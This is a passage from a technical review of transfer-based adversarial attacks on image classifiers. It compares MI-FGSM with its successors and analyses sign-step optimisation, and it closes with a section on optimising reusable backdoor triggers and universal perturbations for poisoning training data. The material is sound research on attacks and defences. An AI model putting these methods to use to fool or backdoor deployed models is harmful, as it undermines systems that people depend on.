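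Targeted attacks transferred much less often, even with a perturbation budget three times as large. At ε = 48, with 20 steps and six surrogates, MI-FGSM made held-out normally trained networks output the chosen class on 11.4% to 17.6% of the images, compared with 3.3% to 9.0% for I-FGSM. Neither method exceeded 1% on an adversarially trained target, although both exceeded 99% on the surrogates.

In 2017, Dong and colleagues entered a competition at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The organisers supplied 5,000 images, set ε between 4 and 16, and ran each adversarial image through every defence that other teams had submitted. Dong and colleagues won both the targeted and untargeted contests. Both entries combined momentum with an ensemble, so the wins don't show how much momentum contributed.

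### Three explanations

Dong and colleagues compare computing an adversarial input to training a model. The surrogate corresponds to the training data, and transfer corresponds to performance on new data. FGSM underfits because it relies on one linear approximation, whereas I-FGSM overfits because it follows the surrogate's gradients too closely. Yin and colleagues use the same analogy. Momentum often helps trained models generalise, so it might help adversarial inputs transfer too, but the analogy doesn't explain how.

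The paper offers three more specific explanations:

- **Escape from poor local maxima.** Networks trained on the same task have similar decision boundaries, but one network may have small pockets of wrong answers that others lack. I-FGSM can climb into such a pocket and stay there. Momentum can carry the input past it.
- **Steadier directions.** Successive steps of MI-FGSM point in more similar directions than those of I-FGSM. Dong and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Averaged over 1,000 images attacked on Inception v3, it was higher for MI-FGSM.
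- **Larger perturbations.** Steps that agree cancel each other less, so the finished perturbation has a greater Euclidean (L2) length. The larger change may itself transfer better.

These three explanations overlap. Dong and colleagues suggest that steadier steps enable the input to escape, and steadier steps also produce the extra length. All three would predict that MI-FGSM transfers better and that its steps agree more.

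### How far the data separate them

The cosine measurement is weak evidence for any of these explanations, because the algorithm makes a high cosine similarity likely. With μ = 1, consecutive running sums share every gradient except the newest, so their signs will usually agree in most coordinates, whether or not this helps the input transfer.

Length is harder to assess because the L∞ budget does not fix it. A coordinate whose steps cancel adds nothing to the length. In the earlier two-coordinate example, MI-FGSM ended 8.9 units from the clean input and I-FGSM ended 8 units away, although both had the same ε.

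Dong and colleagues also compared the attacks under their L2 budget of 16√n. When transferred from Inception v3 to Inception v4, the one-step attack succeeded on 41.0% of the images, the 10-step iterative attack without momentum on 39.9% and the one with momentum on 67.6%. The shared budget does not rule out perturbation length as an explanation, because it is only an upper limit, and an iterative attack reaches it only if all its steps point the same way.

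Suppose that each of the ten steps has length α = ε/10 and that the cosine between any two of them is c. The total distance is then

α√(10 + 90c).

With perpendicular steps (c = 0), the input ends 0.32ε from where it started. The distance is 0.74ε with c = 0.5 and reaches ε only with c = 1. If momentum makes the steps point in more similar directions, it lengthens the perturbation under an L2 budget too, so the L2 experiments do not rule out the length explanation.

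A longer perturbation is not enough to make an attack transfer well. FGSM moves every coordinate with a non-zero gradient by the full ε, so apart from pixels at the limits of their range, MI-FGSM cannot produce a longer perturbation. Yet from Inception v3 to Inception v4, FGSM succeeded on 28.2% of the images and MI-FGSM on 48.8%. The one-step L2 attack also uses its whole budget and transfers less often than the version with momentum. Greater length could still account for part of MI-FGSM's advantage over I-FGSM.

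Transfer peaks near μ = 1, which also suggests that the gradients at later points supply something useful that too much momentum suppresses. A very large μ turns MI-FGSM into FGSM, with perfectly steady steps, so if only steadiness or length mattered, transfer should keep improving as μ rises beyond 1.

The idea that momentum helps attacks escape poor local maxima is compatible with that peak, but it depends on what "poor" means. On the available evidence, it cannot simply mean that the surrogate's loss is low. Both iterative attacks fooled their surrogates on nearly all images, so their white-box success rates could hardly differ. Mądry and colleagues' random restarts also ended with nearly equal losses, though on smaller image sets. If "poor" means that other networks do not share the maximum, the explanation nearly restates the result. It would need a way to recognise such a maximum without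 first testing for transfer.

Attacks on ensembles test the overfitting account indirectly. If I-FGSM overfits to one network's peculiarities, attacking several networks at once should help, and momentum should then add less. Against Inception v3, momentum added 27 to 32 percentage points with a single normally trained surrogate and 16 with the three-network ensemble. Against ResNet v2-152, however, it added 19 to 28 points with one surrogate and 26 with the ensemble. The first result fits the overfitting account well, but the second suggests that momentum helps in a way that an ensemble does not.

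A more direct experiment would shrink MI-FGSM's perturbations to the same L2 length as I-FGSM's and measure transfer again. This would show whether MI-FGSM's advantage comes mainly from the length of its perturbations or from their direction. Dong and colleagues reported how closely successive steps agreed, but not how long the finished perturbations were. The existing data suggest that neither steadier steps nor longer perturbations alone fully explain the advantage, but they do not establish that momentum helps by escaping poor local maxima.

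### Successors under one protocol

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests MI-FGSM and its successors under the same conditions. It uses 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images, ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ε = 16 and 10 steps. The targets are five defences and seven other networks, four of which are vision transformers or related designs. Transformers divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, so they differ substantially from the convolutional networks in the original experiments.

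NI-FGSM (the Nesterov version), VMI-FGSM (variance-tuned) and EMI-FGSM (enhanced momentum) all draw on gradients from points near the current input.

Gradient-norm-penalty methods change the objective to favour inputs where the loss is high but its gradient is small, as it is near a flat maximum. GNP estimates the penalty's effect by comparing gradients at two nearby points. PGN uses a similar difference to approximate the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and steer the input towards a flat region.

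The table gives success rates in per cent. Wang and colleagues' published averages include the surrogate, on which nearly every iterative attack succeeds, so the last column gives averages recalculated over the other twelve targets.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Vision transformer (ViT) | Adversarially trained network | Mean of 12 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.6 | 11.9 | 40.0 | 28.7 |
| I-FGSM | 36.5 | 7.5 | 39.7 | 21.7 |
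| MI-FGSM | 57.9 | 14.5 | 40.6 | 33.1 |
| NI-FGSM | 66.5 | 15.4 | 40.8 | 35.0 |
| GNP | 68.9 | 16.9 | 41.2 | 38.9 |
| VMI-FGSM | 70.8 | 31.9 | 41.9 | 48.8 |
| EMI-FGSM | 84.7 | 25.2 | 43.6 | 50.9 |
| PGN | 88.7 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 68.2 |

Momentum still helps, but MI-FGSM is now a baseline. It has a modest advantage over FGSM on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, with a success rate of 57.9% compared with 54.6%. It does worse than FGSM against DiffPure, a defence that uses a diffusion model to clean the input, at 13.3% compared with 15.8%. Against the transformer ViT, MI-FGSM succeeds on about one image in seven.

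In the column for the adversarially trained network, FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM score within a percentage point of each other, although they differ widely in the other columns. The benchmark counts every wrong label on an adversarial image, including labels that the target would also have got wrong on the clean image. The 36 networks that Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained adversarially for *Defense That Attacks* misclassified between 28% and 50% of clean ImageNet images, so much of the 40% in the benchmark may be ordinary error. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by using only images that every target classified correctly.

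The comparison also allows some attacks more computation than others, because the benchmark fixes the number of steps but not the number of gradient calculations. With the 11 sampling points its designers recommend, EMI-FGSM needs 110 gradients per image over ten steps, while MI-FGSM needs 10. Wang, Lin and colleagues found that transfer rose quickly as they increased the number of points to 11 and only slightly after that. Some of the improvement therefore comes from extra computation. Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report how much computation their attacks use.

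NI-FGSM takes the same amount of computation as MI-FGSM, and its average gain is only about two points. Wang, Lin and colleagues tried looking ahead along the previous gradient instead of the running sum. From Inception v3 to Inception v4, with ε = 16 and 10 steps, this had a success rate of 60.2%, compared with 51.9% for NI-FGSM and 44.5% for MI-FGSM. They argue that the running sum contains too much old information to be a good guide to where to look next. However, their formulas normalise the gradients only in the running sum, so the two look-ahead steps also differ in length, and the test does not isolate the effect of direction.

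The success of PGN has encouraged another explanation of transfer, which is that adversarial inputs transfer better from flat regions of the loss surface. A small difference between two networks can move a sharp peak away from the adversarial input, whereas an input on a broad plateau can keep a high loss. Under this explanation, researchers could identify a "poor local maximum" by measuring flatness on the surrogate alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that flat regions tend to improve transfer, and MEF, the best method in this part of their benchmark, is also designed to find them. But GNP, which penalises the gradient norm as PGN does, averages only 38.9% on the twelve targets, so other differences between these methods must also matter. The comparison does not show that flatness explains MI-FGSM's gains.

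Not all later methods improve on MI-FGSM. AI-FGTM, a variant with adaptive steps, averages 31.0% on the same twelve targets, compared with 33.1% for MI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues attribute such results to unfair comparisons in earlier papers, which often left out strong competitors.

MI-FGSM is still widely used as a component of other attacks. The benchmark's input-transformation attacks use it as their default update and change the image before calculating each gradient. The simplest of them, DIM, randomly resizes and pads the image. This raises the average on the twelve targets from 33.1% to 45.6%, a much larger gain than NI-FGSM's, and DIM also needs only one gradient per step. OPS, which combines image transformations with random perturbations, reaches 90.4%.

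### Robust models as surrogates

The choice of surrogate can matter as much as the update. Awad and colleagues tested whether adversarial training, which makes a network harder to attack directly, also makes it a better surrogate for attacking others. They computed adversarial inputs on four small networks and tried them on eight larger ones, using a normally trained and an adversarially trained version of each network. They used 2,000 ImageNet validation images and ε = 16.

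Their attack, MIG, keeps MI-FGSM's running sum and sign step but replaces the gradient with an integrated gradient. To compute one, the attacker averages the gradients at 20 points between a black image and the current input, then multiplies each coordinate of the average by the input's distance from black at that coordinate. Each figure in the table is the targets' accuracy on the resulting inputs, in per cent, averaged over 32 pairs of surrogate and target, so lower figures mean better transfer.

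| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Normally trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16 | 26.58 |
| Normally trained | 48.09 | 32.88 |

Adversarially trained surrogates produced stronger attacks than normally trained ones, by about 6 percentage points on normally trained targets and 35 on adversarially trained targets. A defender who tested an adversarially trained network only with inputs from normally trained surrogates would therefore have greatly overestimated its resistance to transferred attacks.

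The networks were trained against perturbations of at most ε = 2, an eighth of the limit used in the test, so the result does not show that they would be equally vulnerable within the training limit. It also does not measure the effect of momentum, because all the results in the table come from the same attack.

Awad and colleagues propose that adversarial training leads different networks to use similar features. Integrated-gradient maps for a photograph of an ostrich support this idea, with the adversarially trained DenseNet121 responding mainly to the bird's head, body and legs, and the normally trained one responding more to feather texture and patches of background. A perturbation that disrupts the bird's shape could plausibly mislead many networks, but maps of selected images cannot establish that shared features cause the transfer. The advantage of robust surrogates did extend across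 architectures, from convolutional networks to transformers and vice versa.

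## What sign steps lose in many dimensions

The sign function at the end of each MI-FGSM step discards the size of each coordinate's running sum. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 coordinates, and in that many dimensions the sign of a gradient can be almost perpendicular to the gradient.

### Gain and direction

An FGSM step raises the loss by about ε‖g‖₁. If every added coordinate has a gradient entry of typical size, this gain grows with the number of coordinates n, so white-box attacks become easier as inputs gain dimensions. The gain may not grow if adding coordinates makes the gradient entries smaller. For example, if each pixel is replaced by four copies and the network averages each group of four, the input has four times as many coordinates, but each gradient entry is a quarter as large, so the gain stays the same.

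The angle between the step and the gradient is a separate matter. Suppose that no entry of g is zero. The dot product of sign(g) and g is the sum of |gᵢ| over all coordinates, which is ‖g‖₁. Every entry of sign(g) is 1 or −1, so its Euclidean length is √n. Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives

cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (√n · ‖g‖₂).

*Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2021) derives the same formula and shows that the cosine lies between 1/√n and 1. For the gradient (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) in the earlier FGSM example, the cosine is 0.84, an angle of about 33 degrees.

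Adding dimensions lowers the minimum possible cosine but does not by itself lower the actual cosine. If the gradient's entries are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, their average absolute value is √(2/π) standard deviations, or about 0.80, and the cosine is close to 0.80 for any large n. The cosine falls when a few entries are much larger than the rest. With one entry of 1 and 9,999 entries of 0.000001, it is about 0.01. If the small entries are 0.001 instead, it is about 0.11, even though the largest entry is still a thousand times the size of the others.

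Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019) measured the square of this cosine while training an image classifier in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*. For the gradients their method used, the square stayed above 0.13, so the cosine was at least 0.36. Those were gradients with respect to the network's weights, and input gradients may be more or less concentrated.

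One identity connects the gain and the angle:

ε‖g‖₁ = ε√n · ‖g‖₂ · cos θ.

The sign step has length ε√n, which can make up for a poor direction. In the example with one dominant coordinate, the sign step is 100 times as long as a step that changes only that coordinate by ε, but its cosine with the gradient is about a hundredth as large, so the two steps gain about the same. To first order, the sign step is still the best one in the box. But it also changes 9,999 coordinates that hardly matter, which takes the input much further from the point where the attacker measured the gradient.

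### Noise and irrelevant coordinates

When a coordinate has little effect on the loss, noise can determine the sign of its gradient entry. Summing the gradients from several steps before taking the sign can help. Suppose the true entry is 0.3 and each step adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The probability of getting the right sign is 62% for a single gradient and 83% for the sum of ten. If the noise is identical at every step, the sum is ten times the first gradient, and the probability stays at 62%.

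Karimireddy and colleagues got results that fit this account when they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 images in small random batches, which add noise to the gradient. With 128 images per batch, a sign method without momentum ended 2.2 percentage points below the test accuracy of ordinary gradient descent with momentum, and a sign method with momentum ended 3.2 points below it. With 8 images per batch, the gaps were 36.4 and 6.6 points, so momentum made a large difference to the sign method only when the gradients were very noisy.

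An attack on one image and one fixed network has no such randomness unless the attacker adds it, such as by transforming the image at random. The surrogate's peculiarities have a similar effect, since they change the gradient in ways that other networks do not share. Momentum can average out peculiarities that change as the input moves, but one that persists along the whole path is added to momentum's running sum at every iteration, and the sign function then gives it a full step.

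Momentum also cannot recover information that the attacker discards before adding the gradients. In another example from Karimireddy and colleagues, the task is to minimise x/4 between −1 and 1, using a noisy gradient that is 4 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. The average gradient is correct, but three signs out of four are wrong, so a long sum of raw gradients would have the right sign but a sum of signs would not. With a single coordinate, MI-FGSM's division by the L₁ norm reduces each gradient to its sign, so its running sum would drift the wrong way. With many coordinates, the division preserves their relative sizes within each gradient, so the problem is much weaker unless one coordinate dominates the norm.

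*Stochastic Sign Descent Methods* (2019) analyses a two-dimensional example from the same paper. In one region, each coordinate's noisy sign is correct at most half the time, and sign steps from any point outside the region lead back towards it.

### Attacks that keep the magnitudes

Cheng and colleagues replace the sign step with a step of the same Euclidean length along the gradient. To first order, this multiplies the gain by 1/cos θ if the step stays inside the box. Clipping removes much of that advantage when the gradient is concentrated in a few coordinates. With ε = 16, α = 1.6 and one dominant coordinate among 10,000, the first step would move that coordinate by 160 levels, and clipping would reduce the change to 16. A second version uses an adjustable scale to limit clipping. They report that their methods outperformed sign-based attacks by 9.5% on average in untargeted black-box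 tests.

*Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2023) suggests that the rescaled gradient transfers better because it is closer in angle to the black-box model's gradient than the sign is. But without the sign, small numerical errors in tiny gradient entries can change the result considerably, so the method also uses sampling.

The sign step is hard to outperform in white-box attacks. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared three updates on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8, with the step size tuned separately for each. In the table, lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

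| Update | Accuracy after 1 step (%) | Accuracy after 7 steps (%) | Coordinates at the edge of the box after 7 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step (PGD) | 65.51 | 43.19 | 86.9 |
| Raw gradient, clipped at each step | 58.74 | 44.54 | 59.1 |
| Raw gradient, stored without clipping (RGD) | 55.65 | 42.88 | 70.6 |

The raw gradient did better at first, but many coordinates with small gradients then stayed near their starting values, while sign steps moved them to the edge of the box. Yang and colleagues propose a version called RGD, which lets a stored perturbation grow beyond the box. It clips a copy of the perturbation to compute each gradient, and clips the result at the end.

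*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of adversarial attacks, describes RGD as consistently better than PGD. RGD matched or beat PGD in all 19 combinations of network and budget, but by at most about 1.2 percentage points. RGD's stored perturbation is α times the sum of all past raw gradients, so RGD has memory, like MI-FGSM with μ = 1. The comparison with PGD therefore measures the combined effect of adding memory and removing the sign.

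### Why constant steps need not converge

An ordinary gradient step shrinks as the loss flattens near a maximum, but a sign step stays the same size. Suppose the loss depends on one pixel and is highest when that pixel is 4 levels above its original value. With α = 1.6, I-FGSM moves to 1.6, 3.2 and 4.8, then alternates forever between 3.2 and 4.8, both 0.8 levels from the maximum.

Momentum widens the swings in this example. With μ = 1, the pixel reverses late, reaching 8.0 before it turns back, and is at 1.6 after ten steps. Both methods would reach a best value at the edge of the box, so this kind of failure affects only coordinates whose best value lies inside it.

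Shrinking the steps stops the oscillation but slows convergence. *On Faster Convergence of Scaled Sign Gradient Descent* (2021) shows that sign descent with a fixed step can fail to reach the minimum even of a smooth, strongly convex function. In one of its examples, the steps shrink in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the step number. Sign descent can then approach the minimum, but it loses the fast convergence of ordinary gradient descent, whose error falls by at least a constant factor at each step.

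Karimireddy and colleagues give a convex example in which shrinking the steps does not help at all. The task is to minimise

f(x₁, x₂) = c|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|, with 0 < c < 1,

starting from (1, 1). The minimum is at (0, 0). Because the function has kinks, the method uses a subgradient, which generalises the gradient to such points. Take c = 0.5. While x₁ + x₂ is positive, the subgradient is (1.5, −0.5) if x₁ is larger than x₂, and (−0.5, 1.5) if it is smaller. On the diagonal, where the two are equal, the example uses either one.

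The signs are therefore always (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Every step lowers one coordinate and raises the other by the same amount, so x₁ + x₂ stays at 2 and f never falls below its starting value of 1, whatever the step sizes. The angle between the sign and the subgradient is only 27 degrees, so a reasonable angle at each step does not ensure convergence if the steps always miss the same component.

Karimireddy and colleagues say that their counterexamples extend to sign descent with momentum. In this example, the method remains stuck when μ is below 0.25, because the newest subgradient always determines both signs. At μ = 1, equal numbers of the two subgradients add up to a multiple of (1, 1), and the next step lowers both coordinates. Momentum can therefore recover a component that the individual signs miss, although a constant step size would still prevent the method from settling at the minimum.

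### What a convergence theorem can promise

For a concave loss, every local maximum is a global maximum, so one can prove that an attack approaches the highest loss in the box. The loss of a neural network is generally neither concave nor convex, and theorems for such functions usually give weaker guarantees.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove a convergence guarantee for error feedback, their remedy for sign descent. The method stores the difference between the gradient step and the scaled sign step it takes, then adds that difference to the next gradient step. A component that the sign step neglects accumulates until it changes the signs of a later step. For a smooth loss and noisy gradients of limited size, the theorem gives an upper bound, falling roughly as 1/√T, on the smallest expected squared gradient norm reached in T steps.

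A small gradient can occur at a maximum, a minimum or a saddle point, so guaranteeing a small gradient doesn't guarantee a high loss. The guarantee also applies to the best of the T points, which may not be the last. In an attack with a budget, the highest loss may lie on the edge of the box, where the gradient can be large. A theorem about the surrogate's loss also doesn't establish how another network will respond to the same input.

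### A momentum-based adaptive matrix

AdaMI, the attack from the December 2025 paper by Tao and colleagues, replaces MI-FGSM's sign function as follows:

1. gₜ₊₁ = μₜ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁
2. vₜ₊₁ = β · vₜ + (1 − β) · gₜ₊₁²
3. xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + αₜ · gₜ₊₁ / √vₜ₊₁ )

The squaring, square root and division apply to each coordinate separately, and a tiny constant added to v prevents division by zero. The divisors form the diagonal of the "adaptive matrix". The parameter β controls how quickly old values lose their influence on v.

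Suppose a coordinate's running sum has long been 1 and falls to 0.1. MI-FGSM still takes a full step. With β = 0.9, AdaMI takes about a tenth of a step, because v is still close to 1. This reduces oscillation but does not remove irrelevant coordinates. If a coordinate's sum has always been 0.001, its divisor is also 0.001, so it moves by a full αₜ.

AdaMI's theorem assumes that the loss is concave in the box and that its gradient has a bounded L₁ norm. The steps shrink as αₜ = α/√t, and the decay factor shrinks as μₜ = μλᵗ⁻¹ with λ below 1, so momentum eventually disappears. Under these conditions, the loss at the average of the points visited approaches the maximum, but the attack returns the last point. The appendix gives a full proof for a version without the division by √v and only sketches the extension to AdaMI.

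That extension needs care because a moving average can fall, which makes the effective step grow again. The same group's next paper, *The Power of Decaying Steps*, identifies this as the main obstacle to convergence proofs for methods that use such averages.

### Steps that can only shrink

In that paper, from February 2026, Tao and colleagues call their remedy monotonically decreasing coordinate-wise step sizes, or MDCS. For MI-FGSM, the new lines are

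dₜ,ᵢ = min( 1/|gₜ₊₁,ᵢ|, dₜ₋₁,ᵢ )

xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + αₜ · dₜ · gₜ₊₁ ),

with every dᵢ starting at 1. The factor dᵢ is therefore 1 divided by the largest absolute value that the coordinate's sum has reached, or simply 1 if the sum has never exceeded 1. If a sum reaches 5 and then falls to 0.5, the coordinate moves by a tenth of αₜ. A sum that stays at 0.001 produces a step of only 0.001αₜ, so this update, unlike AdaMI, can leave irrelevant coordinates almost unchanged.

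The entries of an L₁-normalised gradient are so small that the starting value of 1 causes the same problem as NI-FGSM's look-ahead step. Most factors would stay at 1, and ten steps would move the average coordinate by less than a hundredth of a pixel level. The attacks in the paper clearly move coordinates further than that, so the implementation presumably scales the gradients up.

The theorem has essentially the same assumptions as AdaMI's, including a concave loss, shrinking steps and vanishing momentum. It also concerns the average point, and the gap between this point's loss and the maximum falls in proportion to 1/√T. The experiments use a constant αₜ = γε/T, with γ between 2 and 4, so the theorem does not cover the attack as tested.

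Both papers defend the assumption that the loss is concave by pointing out that a successful attack raises the loss and that the box is small. But a rising function can be convex, like x² between 0 and 1. Many image classifiers are linear within separate regions of the input space, and within each region their cross-entropy loss is convex, whereas the theorem requires it to be concave.

Even for a concave loss, the MDCS bound is too weak for a ten-step attack. If the gradient's L₁ norm is at most M, the loss can vary by at most 2εM across the box. The MDCS bound drops below 2εM only when T exceeds 4n, even with the most favourable step size and a tighter estimate of the box's width than the proof uses. For a 224 by 224 colour image, that is about 600,000 steps.

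### Gains over MI-FGSM

Each study used 1,000 ImageNet-type images and ten steps. The AdaMI study used ResNet-34 as the surrogate and ε = 8, while the MDCS study used ResNet-50 and ε = 16. The table gives the success rates of untargeted attacks in per cent. The last column is the average over all normally trained targets, seven for AdaMI and six for MDCS.

| Attack | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception v3 | Visformer-S | Mean |
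|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM (AdaMI study) | 47.2 | 45.8 | 36.8 | 19.0 | 29.2 |
| AdaMI | 51.5 | 49.2 | 38.4 | 20.0 | 31.3 |
| MI-FGSM (MDCS study) | 59.4 | 53.1 | 36.3 | 26.6 | 35.2 |
| MDCS-MI | 67.2 | 60.3 | 41.3 | 30.8 | 39.4 |

AdaMI gained about 2 percentage points on average and MDCS about 4. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, AdaMI's average gain was 3.8 points. With Swin-T, a transformer, it was only 0.4, and AdaMI did worse than MI-FGSM on four of the seven targets. MDCS gained 4.6 points with a vision transformer as the surrogate and 1.6 with VGG-16. Neither method gained more than half a point against an adversarially trained network. The AdaMI figures for VGG-16 also appear elsewhere in the paper as results for DenseNet-121, so one of the labels may be wrong.

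The size of the changes complicates both comparisons. AdaMI altered the images more than MI-FGSM did, as measured by Fréchet Inception distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images. The distance from the clean images was 34.6 for AdaMI and 30.3 for MI-FGSM. In the MDCS experiments, γ made the nominal steps two to four times as large as MI-FGSM's. Success rose with γ and levelled off above 2. A fairer comparison would give MI-FGSM the same larger steps, with clipping.

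Both studies also varied the number of iterations. In the MDCS study, I-FGSM's transfer success from ResNet-50 to Inception v3 fell from 37.1% at 2 steps to 15.5% at 20. MI-FGSM was more stable but also declined, while MDCS-MI was steadier and had a higher success rate. AdaMI was also more stable than MI-FGSM as the number of steps grew. With few steps, however, MI-FGSM could do better, because dividing the budget by fewer steps makes each of its steps larger.

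Tao and colleagues attribute the decline partly to overshooting and oscillation. This explanation is doubtful under the standard rule α = ε/T, because a run of 20 steps uses steps a tenth as large as a run of 2 and so should oscillate less widely around a maximum. If the longer run still transfers less often, overfitting to the surrogate is a more likely cause. They also describe the decline as overfitting later in the paper.

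### Does better convergence improve transfer?

In the AdaMI study's tests of transfer from ResNet-34 to Inception v3, the strongest white-box optimisers did not produce the most transferable inputs. PGD fooled Inception v3 on 20.5% of the images. APGD, which adapts its step size during the attack, reached 20.8%, and AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, reached 20.7%. AdaGrad, which has a standard convergence guarantee for concave losses but no momentum, reached 21.4%. MI-FGSM, which has momentum but no such guarantee, reached 36.8%. All five fooled the surrogate on at least 98.7% of the images.

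In the MDCS study, AutoAttack transferred less often than I-FGSM to every target (13.9% against 18.5% on Inception v3). Convergence therefore probably does not explain most of the benefit of momentum, though it may make a smaller contribution once an attack already uses momentum.

An analogous result from training supports this. In a simulated least-squares problem, Karimireddy and colleagues found that sign descent, with or without momentum, quickly brought the training loss to zero but left the test loss above 0.8. With error feedback, the test loss also went to zero. All these methods minimised the training loss, but they reached different solutions. In the AdaMI paper, Tao and colleagues say that transfer also depends on factors other than the optimiser, including the loss function.

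Better convergence is more clearly useful when the surrogate and the target are the same model and the attack does not already succeed almost every time. Both papers tested this on PrismVLM, a model that answers questions about images. Its accuracy on questions about text in photographs was 56.9% without an attack. MI-FGSM reduced it to 26.0%, MDCS-MI to 22.8% and AdaMI to 21.5%.

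## From a perturbation of one input to a reusable trigger

An attacker can fit an adversarial perturbation to the one input it has to work on, but a trigger has to work on inputs the attacker has never seen. The trigger's objective is therefore an average over many inputs. The MI-FGSM update still applies, but it accumulates averaged gradients. Many published trigger attacks instead use plain sign steps, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or other optimisers.

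### The trigger objective

A targeted attack on a single input lowers J(x + η, c), the loss with respect to the chosen class c. The corresponding problem for a trigger δ is

minimise E[ J(x + δ, c) ] subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where E is the average over the distribution of inputs x, and δ is the same for all of them. If the attacker also controls the model, the weights θ become a second unknown.

Attackers often confine the trigger to a patch. A mask m gives each coordinate a value between 0 and 1, and the triggered input is

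x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ,

where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The trigger overwrites the input where m is 1, leaves it alone where m is 0, and blends with it in between. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to δ is m ⊙ ∇J, with ∇J evaluated at x′, so coordinates outside the patch never move. An 8 by 8 colour patch on a CIFAR-10 image has 192 free coordinates out of 3,072. The first-order gain is a sum over the free coordinates only, so a patch usually needs much larger changes per pixel than a faint pattern across the whole image.

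Sharing one perturbation among many inputs can also reduce its average effect. Suppose that two images have target-loss gradients (1, 0.5) and (−0.8, 0.5). Separate sign steps of size ε would lower their losses by 1.5ε and 1.3ε, an average of 1.4ε. The mean gradient is (0.1, 0.5), so the best shared step is (−ε, −ε), which lowers the first loss by 1.5ε but raises the second by 0.3ε, an average reduction of 0.6ε. To first order, a shared step can never lower the average loss more than separate steps of the same size, because the L₁ norm of an average gradient is at most the average of the L₁ norms. If the gradients of different images were unrelated, their average would shrink towards zero as the number of images grew, and no small trigger could work on an unmodified model.

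### Momentum across batches

Computing the average gradient exactly would take one gradient per available image at every step. An attacker can instead draw a small random batch of images each time. With ḡₜ for the average of ∇J(x + δₜ, c) over the batch, the momentum update becomes

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ḡₜ / ‖ḡₜ‖₁, δₜ₊₁ = clip( δₜ − α · sign(gₜ₊₁) ).

TrojanTO, a 2025 attack on sequence models for continuous control, uses an update of this kind.

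An image that the model already assigns to class c with high probability adds little to the batch gradient ḡₜ, because its cross-entropy loss is nearly flat. Most of ḡₜ therefore comes from the images on which the trigger still fails.

In an attack on one image, momentum averages gradients only along the search path. When optimising a trigger over many images, it also averages gradients from different batches, which reduces sampling noise. If the batches are independent and the true gradient stays the same, the running sum over many steps reduces noise as much as a batch (1 + μ)/(1 − μ) times as large would. For μ = 0.9 this factor is 19, with no extra gradients to compute. For μ = 1 the factor grows with every step.

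The true gradient changes as δ moves, so gradients from older batches were computed for an outdated trigger. If the attacker retrains the model during the search, they were also computed on an outdated model. The best μ for a trigger search may therefore differ from the value near 1 that worked for single images.

### Universal adversarial perturbations

Gradients of different images have a lot in common. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that one small pattern can change an unmodified network's answer on most natural images. The paper calls a perturbation v universal if its norm is at most a set limit and adding it changes the network's label for at least a chosen share of images drawn from the data distribution. This share, the fooling rate, counts changed labels whether or not the original label was right.

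The algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. It skips any image whose label the current v already changes. For each of the others, it uses DeepFool, an earlier attack, to estimate the smallest extra change (in Euclidean length) that would push the image over the decision boundary. It then adds that change to v and projects the result back into the budget. It makes several passes, stopping when the fooling rate on the set is high enough. It doesn't use sign steps or momentum.

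Perturbations computed from 10,000 training images, with an L∞ limit of 10 on the 0–255 scale, fooled six networks on 77.8% to 93.7% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, none of which the algorithm had used. A perturbation computed from only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set. The perturbations also transferred between networks. The one for VGG-19 fooled each of the other five on at least 53% of images, while the one for GoogLeNet fooled the other networks on 39% to 46%.

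Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute this to correlations between decision boundaries near different images. They computed the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary for each of many images, and found that most of these directions lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input. A random vector of Euclidean length 2,000 changed CaffeNet's prediction for 10% of images. A random vector of the same length from the span of the 100 leading directions changed it for nearly 38% of new images, and the universal perturbation changed it for 85%. The shared subspace therefore explains part of the effect, and the choice of direction within it explains much of the rest.

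Most perturbed images also received one of a few "dominant" labels, although the algorithm did not target any label. An attacker who wants a particular label can replace the DeepFool step with descent on the average target loss, which is the objective for optimising a trigger on a fixed model.

Such a perturbation is a natural starting point for a trigger because it already moves unseen inputs towards the target, and this leaves the model less to learn during training. It also transfers between networks, so it is likely to have some effect on a model the attacker has never seen. Its effect on unmodified models makes the distinction between backdoors and adversarial inputs less clear.

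### Optimising the trigger on a clean model first

The simplest approach is to find δ on a fixed clean surrogate and then use it to poison training data. *Silent Killer* (Lederer, Maimon and Rokach, 2023) computes a targeted universal perturbation that moves images from one source class to the target class. Its optimiser, I-FGSM, has no momentum.

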